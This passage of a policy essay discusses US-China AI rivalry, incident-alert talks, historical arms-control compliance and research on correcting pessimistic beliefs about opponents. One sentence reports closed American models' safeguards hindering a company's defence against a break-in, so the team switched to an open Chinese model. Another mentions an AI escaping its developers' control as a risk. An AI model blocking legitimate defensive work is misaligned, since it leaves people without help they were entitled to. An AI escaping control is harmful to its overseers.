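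China's reaction to the controls would not show which model is right, because both predict that China would build its own chips. A frightened state would do so to avoid depending on an enemy, and an ambitious one would do so to win. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that China has ordered few of the chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to develop its own.

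### What the two governments have said

In 2025 American officials talked mostly about winning. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and the White House titled its July AI plan *Winning the Race*. Chinese officials talked more about shared danger. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos against disorderly competition, and three days after the American plan was released, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. But China had been aiming since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, so it may still have wanted to win despite its milder language.

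Trump and Xi discussed AI safeguards in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In September, Bessent proposed that each government alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip controls, the subject the two sides had most to argue about.

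Trump's public statements that week were much less cooperative than his treasury secretary's proposal. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump told the United Nations the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China did too. Within hours, Xi Jinping stood beside him at the White House and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

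Even so, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, it was still not publicly known who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

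The governments described the agreement in different words. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, and the Chinese one calls it AI. The name is unimportant, but the two sides' accounts also differed on a more important point in November, after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The account from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on AI security risks and for human control, but mentions no military agreement. The presidents may still have made one. But if one government later accuses the other of breaking it, they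 will first have to establish what they agreed.

In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue with China should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides expected to share methods of testing advanced models before release. He also said that they should have no illusions about their differences (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Neither side has promised to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

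An alert channel makes sense for two governments that distrust each other, because neither wants to mistake an AI that has escaped its developers' control for a deliberate attack. Joining the channel requires little sacrifice, so it is weak evidence that either government would accept a pause. Using it could provide better evidence, because a government that promptly reported its own embarrassing failure would be giving up secrecy that a cheat would rather keep.

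### Whose promises are worth less?

Americans who expect China to cheat can point to assurances Xi Jinping gave in September 2015. He said China had no intention of militarising the disputed Spratly Islands, but China later put missiles there. He also agreed with President Obama that neither government would steal commercial secrets by hacking. Security companies saw Chinese theft decline at first, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

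Chinese officials have their own reasons for doubting American promises. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. It has joined and left the Paris climate agreement twice. Its chip policy can also change from one week to the next. The Commerce Department announced new restrictions on the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting. That Thursday, the two presidents held hands and briefly hugged, as Ng (2026) describes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

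The two complaints are about different risks. A government that openly leaves a pause gives the other a chance to start building again, while one that cheats secretly may win before anyone notices. In the earlier two-player example, a good chance of catching secret work in time greatly lowered the trust a pause required. An open withdrawal is certain to be noticed, so it should be even easier to tolerate. But this assumes that the abandoned side can rejoin the race on equal terms. Bessent thinks China's own chips are probably many years behind, and if he is right, Chinese officials have good reason to fear even a withdrawal that the United States announces in advance.

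Public opinion gives American politicians little reason to risk trusting China. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 77 per cent of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of the country and 33 per cent considered it an enemy. People can dislike a country and still expect it to keep an agreement that suits it, so these figures don't measure how many Americans expect China to cheat. But they suggest that a president who trusted China and turned out to be wrong would get little sympathy.

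In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that there was little evidence of China rushing to build superintelligence, rather than using ordinary AI across its economy. He also argues that the story of a race could help to start one. He and Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that merely talking about a race might push developers to neglect safety. American companies also have an interest in the story, because they can cite China when they argue against regulation.

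Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim about China's aims can go out of date. Even if China wasn't racing in 2025, it could have started since, perhaps because it heard so often that its rival was racing. In that case, a spy who reported the change would be right, and Ó hÉigeartaigh would also be right that talk of a race had caused it.

### How the other side sees it

Robert Wright, a journalist who has written several books on cooperation and conflict, thinks the main obstacle to governing AI is psychological. In *The God We Deserve*, a June 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he recommends "cognitive empathy", meaning understanding how an opponent sees a situation. This doesn't require sharing the opponent's feelings or agreeing with them.

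His main example is the chip controls. Americans generally explain them as a defence against what China might do with advanced AI. Wright says people in China widely believe that the United States simply wants to keep a rising power down. He gives no survey to support this, but he argues that American officials need to know what the Chinese believe, even if it is completely mistaken, because Chinese officials will act on it.

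Wright also describes how news reaches one country and not the other. He asked his interviewer, Nathan Labenz, whether he had heard that China once ordered a plane from Boeing for its leaders and found it full of listening devices, some in the bedroom. Labenz hadn't, but Wright said everyone in China had. Wright wasn't certain the story was true, though Western newspapers reported it in 2002.

Fears about AI itself can be equally one-sided. In November Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to break into computer systems. Two months earlier, Clément Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, had told the UN Security Council about a break-in by OpenAI's models. His team tried to defend itself with closed American models, but the models' safeguards hindered this, so the team switched to an open Chinese model.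 A Chinese official could make Bessent's argument about American models.

Wright's advice is harder to apply when a rival has both fears and ambitions. He sees no evidence that China wants to impose its system of government on the world, though he concedes that Xi has concentrated power and that China has sometimes bullied its neighbours. But China has never had the power that superintelligence might give it. Its restraint so far is weak evidence of how it would use that power, just as repaying ten loans of $20 is weak evidence that a borrower would repay $20,000. The same is true of the United States, and Chinese officials presumably know this.

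Wright hopes that what he calls "organic transparency" can supplement inspections. When business people, scientists and performers from two countries meet regularly and have drinks together, each country learns a lot about what is going on in the other. He points out that during the Cold War Americans didn't worry about secret plots in France or Britain. Knowing those countries so well may be part of the reason, but Americans mixed so freely with the French and British because they were already allies. Some contact of this kind already takes place between the United States and China. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of meetings at think tanks and universities, where American and Chinese experts discuss the dangers they share.

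### Would governments act at all?

Even if governments trusted each other, they might not take the danger seriously enough to act. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that many AI safety researchers took this for granted. She wrote that they were prepared to try designing a godlike, perfectly good machine, but thought it delusional to try to get people to stop building dangerous ones, because too many people would have to coordinate. She thought they should hold both plans to the same standard.

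Countries have often held back from valuable technologies without any treaty. Grace's examples include human cloning and the genetic modification of people, which hardly anyone pursues although a country might gain from them. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Very different countries have ended up with similar rules, which Grace takes as a sign that constant contest is a poor description of how nations behave. Her examples are weaker evidence about AI because cloning could not have given one country military control over the others, as people who expect a race think AI could.

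Grace also objected to strategists who assume that "we" means the United States. If American officials would gladly slow down if not for China, then China is well placed to help, because it could propose a mutual slowdown and the Americans would accept. She suspected that people too easily sort the world into "us" and "them", and end up expecting the enemy to believe falsehoods because believing them would help it race.

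Grace even questioned whether one side should race if it knows that the other is racing. In one of her models, AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom if nobody works on safety, and the rival puts all its effort into speed. If you put all yours into safety, you are certain to lose the race, but half of your safety work also benefits the rival. That is the best choice in this example, even though the rival would use its victory slightly worse than you would, because losing to a rival with fairly safe AI is better than winning with unsafe AI. She says the model probably isn't very good, and the result depends on the rival using what you discover. Still, it suggests that a government with no hope of an agreement could work on safety instead of racing.

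In the comments on the essay, readers disagreed about how far to trust people outside their own circle. One AI researcher had found that ordinary people easily understood the danger, and worried that the AI safety community was planning drastic measures because it discounted what everyone else might do. Another reader replied that the pandemic had shown how hostile the world was to cooperation, and expected more betrayals like the enormous fraud a prominent member of the community had just committed. A third argued that if the community had misjudged one of its own so badly, its members had less reason to think themselves more honest than outsiders and more reason to work with them.

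The sceptics' best argument was that even honest governments which understood the danger probably wouldn't respond sensibly, since there are many more ways to make things worse than better. One reader noted that OpenAI's founders took the danger seriously, yet at first hoped to give the technology to everybody. Another sceptic had asked why governments would act together against dangerous AI when they hadn't banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

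Governments have since done more than the most pessimistic readers expected, but less than Grace hoped. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England acknowledging that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The European Union passed a broad AI law in 2024. President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began, Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for the most dangerous virus experiments. Governments do respond, but slowly, and a new government may reverse its predecessor's measures.

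Grace's suggestion about China has been only partly tested, because China has spoken of shared danger and human control but has not proposed a mutual slowdown. Trump told reporters in September that he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve America's lead. His answer suggests that he might refuse a slowdown even if he were sure that China would keep to it.

### The secret Soviet weapons programme

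The Biological Weapons Convention is the best historical example for cynics who expect other governments to defect. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. Countries began signing the convention in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. It banned developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three sponsoring governments, but in the early 1970s it was secretly expanding its own weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian pharmaceutical work. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people.

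In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured American institutions to defend this explanation, and some eminent American scientists found it plausible. Professional contact, which Wright hopes will reveal secrets, at first helped to protect this one. It helped to expose the secret after the Soviet Union collapsed, when two Russian pathologists who had hidden tissue from the victims shared their findings with American colleagues. By then Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist at Biopreparat, had defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

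Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, moved to the United States that year. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he writes that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon and thought the Americans were hiding their weapons more carefully. In December 1991 he joined a Soviet delegation that visited former weapons sites in the United States. He found no sign of a weapons programme and resigned soon afterwards.

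His suspicion was wrong, but he had some reason for it. The Americans continued their research on defences against germ warfare, which the convention allows but which uses the same germs. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that American intelligence had also fed the Soviets false information around 1970 to suggest that the United States still had a secret biological programme. If the Soviets believed it, the Americans helped to provoke the cheating they later complained about.

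The theory of self-fulfilling suspicion fits Alibek and his colleagues well, because they thought they were keeping up with an enemy that had broken its promise. But Alibek had worked for years on weapons meant to kill enormous numbers of people, and it would have comforted him to think that the other side was doing the same.

The people who ordered the work had other motives. Soviet biology had fallen far behind during the decades when the state suppressed genetics, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist, persuaded the leadership that a weapons programme would help the field catch up. The military also refused to open its biological laboratories to foreign inspectors, even after Soviet delegates had visited the American sites. Those visits should have made the military less secretive if its main reason for secrecy was fear of an American programme. The cynic is therefore probably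 right about the Soviet leaders, though many of the people who carried out their orders believed they were responding to American cheating.

The United States lost very little when Nixon gave up its biological weapons first. His advisers thought the weapons unreliable, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In stag hunt terms, the loss from misplaced trust was small, so the Americans could cooperate without much confidence that the Soviets would do the same. A country that paused its AI development while a rival secretly carried on could lose far more.

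### A treaty that both sides kept

The same two governments signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START, in July 1991, when the Soviet biological programme was still running. Under its counting rules, the treaty limited each side to 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union broke up before the treaty took effect, and Russia and three other new states took over its obligations. Both sides met the limits by December 2001, and the treaty stayed in force until 2009. They argued about details of compliance throughout, but neither secretly built up its forces beyond the limits.

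They still had not learned to trust each other. But START allowed inspections, and cheating would have brought little advantage even if undetected. A government that hid 100 extra warheads would have exceeded its limit by less than 2 per cent and would still have been vulnerable to the other side's thousands. A germ laboratory was much easier to hide, and one effective weapon from it could have mattered a great deal.

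How easily a government could hide an AI project depends on what it takes to build superintelligence. If a few hundred researchers with a modest number of chips could do it, the project would be as easy to hide as the work of Biopreparat, the secret Soviet bioweapons programme, and far more valuable to a government that cheated. If it takes data centres that use as much electricity as a city, hiding the project would be harder, more like hiding a missile base.

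## Whether argument can change the expectation

A company or government that expects its rivals to cheat will be reluctant to pause, however hard it is to hide an AI project. People who want a pause can try to change its mind by arguing about the payoffs, which are how good or bad each outcome would be. They can also argue that the rivals would be willing to pause too, or argue about the rivals' motives, for example by denying that they want to dominate the world.

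An argument about payoffs can change a decision without changing anyone's opinion of the rival. Suppose an executive puts P(doom) at 12 per cent and thinks his rival is 60 per cent likely to pause. In the earlier two-player example, he should keep building, because he would need to be 81 per cent sure that the rival will pause. If a safety researcher persuades him that P(doom) is 20 per cent, he needs to be only 44 per cent sure and should pause, though he trusts his rival no more than before. If the rival accepts the same argument, the rival also becomes more likely to pause.

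Evidence of danger may not be enough by itself. GovAI (2019) surveyed Americans and concluded that anyone who warns them about an arms race with China must also explain the trade-offs between policies. Otherwise a listener can agree that a race would be dangerous and still want to win it.

An argument that rivals are willing to cooperate doesn't have to assume they are nice. A diplomat might say that China's leaders would keep to a pause because they fear losing control of AI themselves, and even someone who thinks those leaders are ruthless could accept that. Researchers can also measure willingness to cooperate, at least among people who have no reason to lie about it.

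Motives are the hardest to argue about, because nobody can observe them and the same behaviour usually fits several. The listener may also suspect the motives of the person making the argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, includes a speaker who attributed warnings of extinction to status anxiety. On this account, prominent men in science are used to being the cleverest people around and feel threatened by AI. The warnings could be true even if the speaker is right about the men. But a listener who accepts the explanation has little reason to examine the evidence, and a scientist who denies being anxious about his status will probably seem anxious about it.

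### How a warning can discredit the person who gives it

Sabien writes that if someone already thinks you are a manipulator, trying to convince them otherwise is "already sort of self-defeating". An example with invented numbers shows how the attempt can be self-defeating even when the listener reasons perfectly.

Suppose you run an AI company and think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new training method is dangerous. A rival warns you not to use it. You think an honest rival would give this warning 90 per cent of the time if the method were dangerous and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. A rival who wanted to slow you down would give it either way. If you were certain that your rival was honest, the warning should raise your estimate of the danger to 69 per cent. If you thought the rival was equally likely to be honest or trying to trick you, it should raise your estimate only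 to 30 per cent. It should also make you 79 per cent sure that the rival is trying to trick you, because a trickster would always give the warning and an honest rival would give it only about a quarter of the time. So even if the rival is honest and the warning is true, it should raise your suspicion of them by 29 percentage points and your estimate of the danger by only 10.

A reader of Sabien's essay thought the situation was less hopeless than Sabien made it sound. The reader suggested that Sabien could have told Mitchell, the man who accused him of manipulation, that he was sorry it had come across that way, and asked for help understanding what he was missing. The reader stressed that this works much better if you really are sorry and want to know, even if you learn only how the other person reached a mistaken conclusion. It also differs from ordinary persuasion because you ask the suspicious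 person for information instead of asking them to believe you.

Sabien replied with a story about a "Person X", apparently himself. Person X met someone to talk over a quarrel and began by saying that his job was to listen. He heard their complaints and apologised without asking for anything in return, and they thanked him. Years later the same person joined in attacking him behind his back, disparaged the apology and falsely claimed that he had made demands. When he wrote to them about something else that day, they showed no resentment. Sabien said he would bet several hundred dollars to one that a dozen neutral observers would have found the apology sincere.

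The reader then imagined the other person's view of the story. Perhaps they thought Person X had apologised only to protect his reputation, and they accepted the apology because refusing would have made them look bad. The reader compared this to a smoker who is cured in a hypnotist's office but starts again after losing a job. A careful hypnotist asks the patient to imagine losing the job, to see whether the urge comes back. Person X could similarly have asked, "If you're telling people in three months that I didn't mean this, why will that be?"

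These are anecdotes, each told from one side, so they give little idea of how often sincere curiosity works. The reader practised for several years on the most unreasonable person they had ever met before they learned to get along with her. Diplomats who meet regularly might have that much time. Even if they don't win trust, they can learn something by asking what would persuade the other side that a promise was genuine.

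### Davis's case for evidence instead of trust

Zack Davis accepts that trust helps people share chores, but he doubts that it helps them find out what is true. His argument in *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World* runs roughly as follows:

1. There is only one reality, so two people who reason perfectly and report their beliefs honestly should end up agreeing. Davis bases this on a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann.
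2. They aren't doing each other a favour when they agree. If you have just read the timetable and tell me that the bus will come in six minutes, I believe you for the same reason that I believe a barometer, which is that your report is good evidence.
3. Most disagreements that people care about go on and on. At least one side must therefore be acting as if it wanted something other than the truth, though it may not realise this.
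4. Such disagreements are really conflicts of interest in disguise.
5. People resolve conflicts of interest by each giving the other some of what they want. In a dispute about facts, this means indulging each other's biases.

Davis illustrates the danger with two people looking at grey objects. Jade mistakes a fifth of them for green, and Ruby mistakes a fifth of them for red. If each tries to see things the other's way, they may agree that a fifth are green and a fifth are red. They will get along better, but each will now be wrong about two fifths of the objects instead of one fifth. To get the right answer, Jade has to check a colour chart instead of taking Ruby's word. Davis says he likewise wants people to think his arguments through and tell him what he got wrong, rather than trust him.

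His advice works well in the example of the rival's warning. Suppose the rival gives you an experiment you can repeat yourself. It would produce a worrying result 90 per cent of the time if the method were dangerous and 10 per cent if it weren't. If you get the worrying result, your estimate of the danger should rise to 69 per cent, even if you are certain the rival wants to slow you down. You would still have to check that the rival hadn't run twenty experiments and given you the only alarming one.

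Several readers objected to Davis's use of Aumann's theorem. The theorem applies to two people who begin with the same assumptions and whose current opinions are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on. One reader pointed out that it describes where perfect reasoners end up but doesn't guarantee that they get there quickly. Others said that people may disagree about what counts as evidence, may lack the time to share everything they know, or may have to keep some of it secret. Lasting disagreement is therefore weaker evidence of bias than Davis suggests.

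The objection that matters most for the Dark World is that a false suspicion can stop two honest people from agreeing. As one reader put it, if I wrongly believe that you are a "bus arrival time scammer", we won't agree about the bus even though neither of us is lying. In the example of the rival's warning, an honest rival may be convinced of the danger while you stay at 30 per cent. If you each then follow Davis's reasoning and take the disagreement as a sign that the other isn't interested in the truth, you will trust each other even less.

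Another reader argued that honest reporting is itself a form of cooperation. A company can choose to hide its safety tests, and competitors have good reasons to keep useful information from each other. Even if a company can evaluate a rival's evidence without trusting the rival, the rival may need to trust the company before sharing any.

The same reader gave "You are going to do the dishes" as an example of a statement whose truth depends on what people decide. "Our rivals will break the pause" is the same kind of statement, because the rivals' decision depends partly on what they expect of us. Nothing like a colour chart can settle it in advance. Davis's method is therefore better suited to questions about how dangerous AI is, or whether a country has cheated in the past, than to predictions about whether people will cooperate. Researchers can, however, find out how willing people are to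 cooperate if others do, and tell everyone the answer.

### Telling people what their opponents think

Some of the best evidence comes from American politics, where many people think the other party is out to destroy democracy. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* (Pasek, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 2,200 Americans in two studies and found that supporters of both parties valued things like free and fair elections. But in the two studies, Democrats thought the average Democrat valued them 56 and 77 per cent more than the average Republican did, and Republicans thought the average Republican valued them 82 and 88 per cent more than the average Democrat did.

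Someone who expects opponents to rig the next election has a reason to rig it first. In *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, Alia Braley and colleagues (2023) found that the more partisans thought their opponents were willing to subvert democratic norms, the more willing they were to do so themselves. In two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 participants, the researchers then told partisans that their opponents were more committed to democracy than they had thought. Those partisans became more committed to democracy themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who broke its rules. The researchers chose at random who received this information, so differences in character can't explain the change.

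Joseph Mernyk and colleagues (2022) did the same with political violence in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence*. Participants overestimated the other party's support for violence and its willingness to take part in it by 245 to 442 per cent. A short correction reduced their own support for violence by 34 per cent in one experiment and their willingness to take part by 44 per cent in another. Support was still lower about a month later. Most participants had little enthusiasm for violence to begin with, so these large proportional reductions were small in absolute terms.

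Corrections have also worked in a more violent conflict. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes research on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict with Jewish and Arab citizens. Large majorities of both groups opposed violence, but each thought the other was much less opposed to it. People who learned the other group's actual views became more opposed to violence themselves.

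In the largest test so far, the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, Jan Voelkel and colleagues (2024) tried 25 ways of making American politics less hostile, chosen from proposals by academics and campaigners, on 32,059 people. Many made participants dislike the other party less. The most effective at this introduced them to sympathetic people with different views or emphasised what the parties had in common. But the methods that most reduced support for undemocratic practices either corrected false beliefs about what the other side wanted or warned that democracy could collapse. These methods targeted beliefs about others' willingness to cooperate or about the payoffs. Making opponents seem more likeable did less to reduce that support, which suggests that people who argue for cooperation need not spend much effort defending the other side's character.

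All these experiments measured what people said in surveys. None tested whether participants would actually let an opponent win an election, and some participants may have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for.

### Does behaviour change too?

A study in Saudi Arabia came closer to measuring real decisions. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that most of the young married men they surveyed in Riyadh privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. The researchers told some of the men the true figure, then offered all of them the chance to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the men who were told the figure, 32 per cent signed their wives up, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Three to five months later, the wives of the men who were told were also more likely to have applied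 and interviewed for a job outside the home.

Rui Pei, the psychologist Jamil Zaki and their colleagues have tried something similar with students. *Bridging the empathy perception gap fosters social connection* (2025) reports their survey of 5,192 undergraduates, who considered their fellow students less caring than those students considered themselves. Those who saw their peers as least caring took fewer social risks, such as starting a conversation with a stranger, and became more isolated over time. In two field experiments, the researchers showed students how much empathy their peers reported and encouraged them to take more social risks. The students became more sociable, and months later they had larger social networks.

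This gives some support to Sabien's account, because the students acted on a more hopeful expectation and seem to have benefited. But the encouragement they received may explain part of the benefit. It is also hard to tell how much the students had underestimated one another, since people probably overstate how caring they are.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reviews research on pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others don't. It says that behaviour changes rapidly when people's real views are revealed. Research on climate change gives more reason for doubt.

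Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, surveyed 8,000 American adults and found that 79 per cent thought people should try to fight global warming. On average, participants put the figure at 61 per cent. Each participant also divided $450 between themselves and a climate charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out some of the choices. Those who had learned the true figure gave $16 more than those who hadn't, an increase of 6.3 per cent. Telling people instead that 62 per cent of Americans were trying to fight global warming raised donations by $12. Both facts also increased support for policies such as a carbon tax, and had more effect on people who doubted that climate change was real or dangerous.

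Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) had less success in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, a survey of 3,653 people in 11 countries. In every country, people underestimated how many of their compatriots believed that humans contribute to climate change. Telling them the true figure had almost no effect. They may have become slightly more willing to voice their opinion, but the change was small enough to be chance. These participants learned only that others recognised the problem, whereas Andre and colleagues told people that others were acting or thought everyone should.

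*Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes research in which Kevin Tiede and colleagues asked people for real money. In one survey, 37 per cent of participants said they would give 1 per cent of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but only 4 per cent did so when the researchers gave them the chance. Participants guessed that 34 per cent of the others would say yes and that 23 per cent would pay, so they slightly underestimated how many would say yes and greatly overestimated how many would pay. In two further surveys, people who heard that 68 per cent of others were willing to give became more willing to say yes themselves, but there was no obvious effect on how many paid.

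This result contradicts Andre and colleagues less than it seems to. If only 4 per cent of people give, raising that by 6.3 per cent would add about a quarter of a percentage point, which surveys of this size couldn't detect. Giving was also much easier for Andre's participants, who were giving away part of $450 they had only just received. Together the studies suggest that correcting pessimistic beliefs can increase cooperation a little when cooperating requires a fairly small sacrifice. There is little evidence that it does so when the sacrifice is large, as it would be for a company that paused its AI development.

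Tiede's results also show that telling people the truth about others can reassure them only if the truth is better than they expected. People seem to be too pessimistic about their opponents' commitment to democracy, but Tiede's participants were far too optimistic about one another's donations. An accurate report on how many AI companies had kept expensive safety promises might likewise lower the expectations of readers who were already cynical.

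### What people think others think about slowing AI

Many Americans would like AI development to slow down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Another poll, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

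Pollsters don't seem to have asked people how many others they think share these views. Research on climate change suggests they would guess too low. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* reports that 80 to 90 per cent of Americans underestimated public support for major climate policies. But Tiede and colleagues found that people generally overestimate small percentages and underestimate large ones. If this tendency is the main cause of the error, people might guess that a 64 per cent majority is somewhere in the fifties, and the true figure wouldn't surprise them much.

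A survey designed to help with a pause would have to ask a different question, because someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may still oppose slowing down while China carries on. Researchers could ask people in both countries whether they would support a slowdown if the other country joined it, and what share of people in each country they think would say yes. If both publics were willing and each thought the other wasn't, it would be worth trying to correct them. If either public was unwilling, expectations wouldn't be the only problem.

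### Why it matters who else has heard

Each of the Saudi husbands could act on what he had learned without waiting for the others, but in a stag hunt, learning privately that others are willing may not be enough for someone to cooperate.

Suppose you run one of two AI companies, and you should pause if the other is more than 44 per cent likely to pause. A mediator tells you in private that your rival would gladly pause if it expected you to. You believe this, but you think there is only an even chance that the mediator has told your rival the same about you. Even if your rival would be 80 per cent likely to pause after hearing this, the overall chance is only 40 per cent, so you should keep building. Even 40 per cent is too high, because a rival who has heard the news will have the same doubts about what you have heard. If the mediator instead tells you both in the same room, neither of you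 has to wonder what the other has heard. You can then put the chance at 80 per cent, and both of you should pause.

The mediator creates common knowledge in that room. A televised announcement can do the same for millions of people, as long as they know that everyone else is watching. The announcements in Baliga and Sjöström's model of an arms race are public in the same way.

Common knowledge can bring sudden change. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* describes the political scientist Timur Kuran's argument that a regime can survive for years because its opponents don't realise how many of them there are, and then collapse once they find out. But a public announcement can also do harm. If the mediator calls a meeting and one company won't say it would pause, everyone in the room will learn that. The mediator would be wise to ask each company in private first.

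### Executives and officials

Most of these experiments studied members of the public. A few executives and officials would decide whether to pause AI development, and they might not respond in the same way.

There is some evidence that politicians respond to such corrections. James Druckman and colleagues (2023) found that correcting American legislators' mistaken beliefs about people in the other party made the legislators less supportive of undemocratic practices. But like the voters, the legislators were answering a survey and didn't have to give anything up.

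Averages are also less useful to an executive than to a voter. A voter who learns that her opponents are more committed to democracy than she thought can feel safer even though a few of them aren't. But a single defector can make a pause among AI companies fail. With four rivals, as in the earlier example, an executive should pause only if each rival is at least about 82 per cent likely to do so, so a report that raised her estimate for each from 60 to 80 per cent wouldn't change her decision. In Fetchenhauer and Dunning's experiment, people became less cynical after seeing what dozens of strangers had done with real money, but there are only a few leading AI companies, and none has had the chance to keep or break an agreed pause.

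It would also be harder to find out what rivals think. A pollster can promise voters anonymity, and few voters gain by misleading the other party about their views on elections. A survey of the heads of the leading AI companies couldn't be meaningfully anonymous, and each would like the others to slow down, whatever they planned to do themselves. A government would have similar reasons to discount what Chinese officials told a visiting researcher. Ordinary employees might answer more honestly, but they don't decide whether to slow down.

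A government also cannot rely on public opinion in the other country to keep its leaders from breaking a pause. *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, a study of American attitudes to democracy, found that both parties' supporters overwhelmingly rejected political violence and breaches of democratic norms, even as such behaviour surged among politicians. It concludes that leaders can undermine democracy without public support, and presumably they could break a pause without it as well.

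Leaders may also be mistaken about their own side. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes research by You and Lee, who found that partisans overestimated how much most members of their own party wanted them to hate the other party. Correcting this belief reduced support for violence. An American politician who privately favours a slowdown might keep quiet because they expect voters to call it surrender to China.

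Politicians do misjudge voters' views. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) found that candidates for American state legislatures thought their constituents were considerably more conservative than they really were. A politician who learned from a campaigner that fewer than half of Americans put a high priority on competing with China might become more willing to publicly support a slowdown. They could check the claim by commissioning their own poll, so they wouldn't have to trust the campaigner or China.

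## What actions can build trust where words fail

Sabien doesn't expect argument to get anyone out of the Dark World. He thinks a distrustful person needs many good experiences, and that these must contradict the suspicion so plainly that no dark explanation fits them. He compares building this trust to planting a desert in the novel *Dune*, where grass has to hold the sand before anything larger can grow. He also warns that half-hearted help does harm.

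His main example is Beth Thomas, an American girl who suffered extreme neglect and abuse as a young child. At six she threatened to kill her adoptive parents in their sleep, and they locked her in her room at night. Therapists spent years drilling her in the outward behaviour of an affectionate child while adults protected her from further abuse. She became a nurse, worked with abused children and defended the people who had treated her.

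Sabien mentions that the treatment was controversial, but not that a Colorado jury later convicted one of the therapists, Connell Watkins, over the death of a ten-year-old girl who suffocated during a different "rebirthing" session. Thomas may have recovered because of her therapy, or in spite of it, because she was young and had left an abusive home. We can't tell which from one case. Her carers also controlled everything around her for years, which nobody can do for a company or a government.

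### Groups that recovered

Better evidence comes from groups that experimenters first led into failure and then tried to rescue. In *A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2006), four players formed a firm, and each chose how many hours to work hard, from 0 to 40. Everyone's bonus depended on the lowest number anyone chose, as in van Huyck's effort game. At first, a player who went from 0 to 10 hours lost 50 points for certain and got back 60 only if the other three did the same, so the move was worthwhile only if the player was about 94 per cent sure of each colleague. Brandts and Cooper's 2004 working paper reports that after ten rounds, 45 of the 58 firms had at least one player choosing 0 hours.

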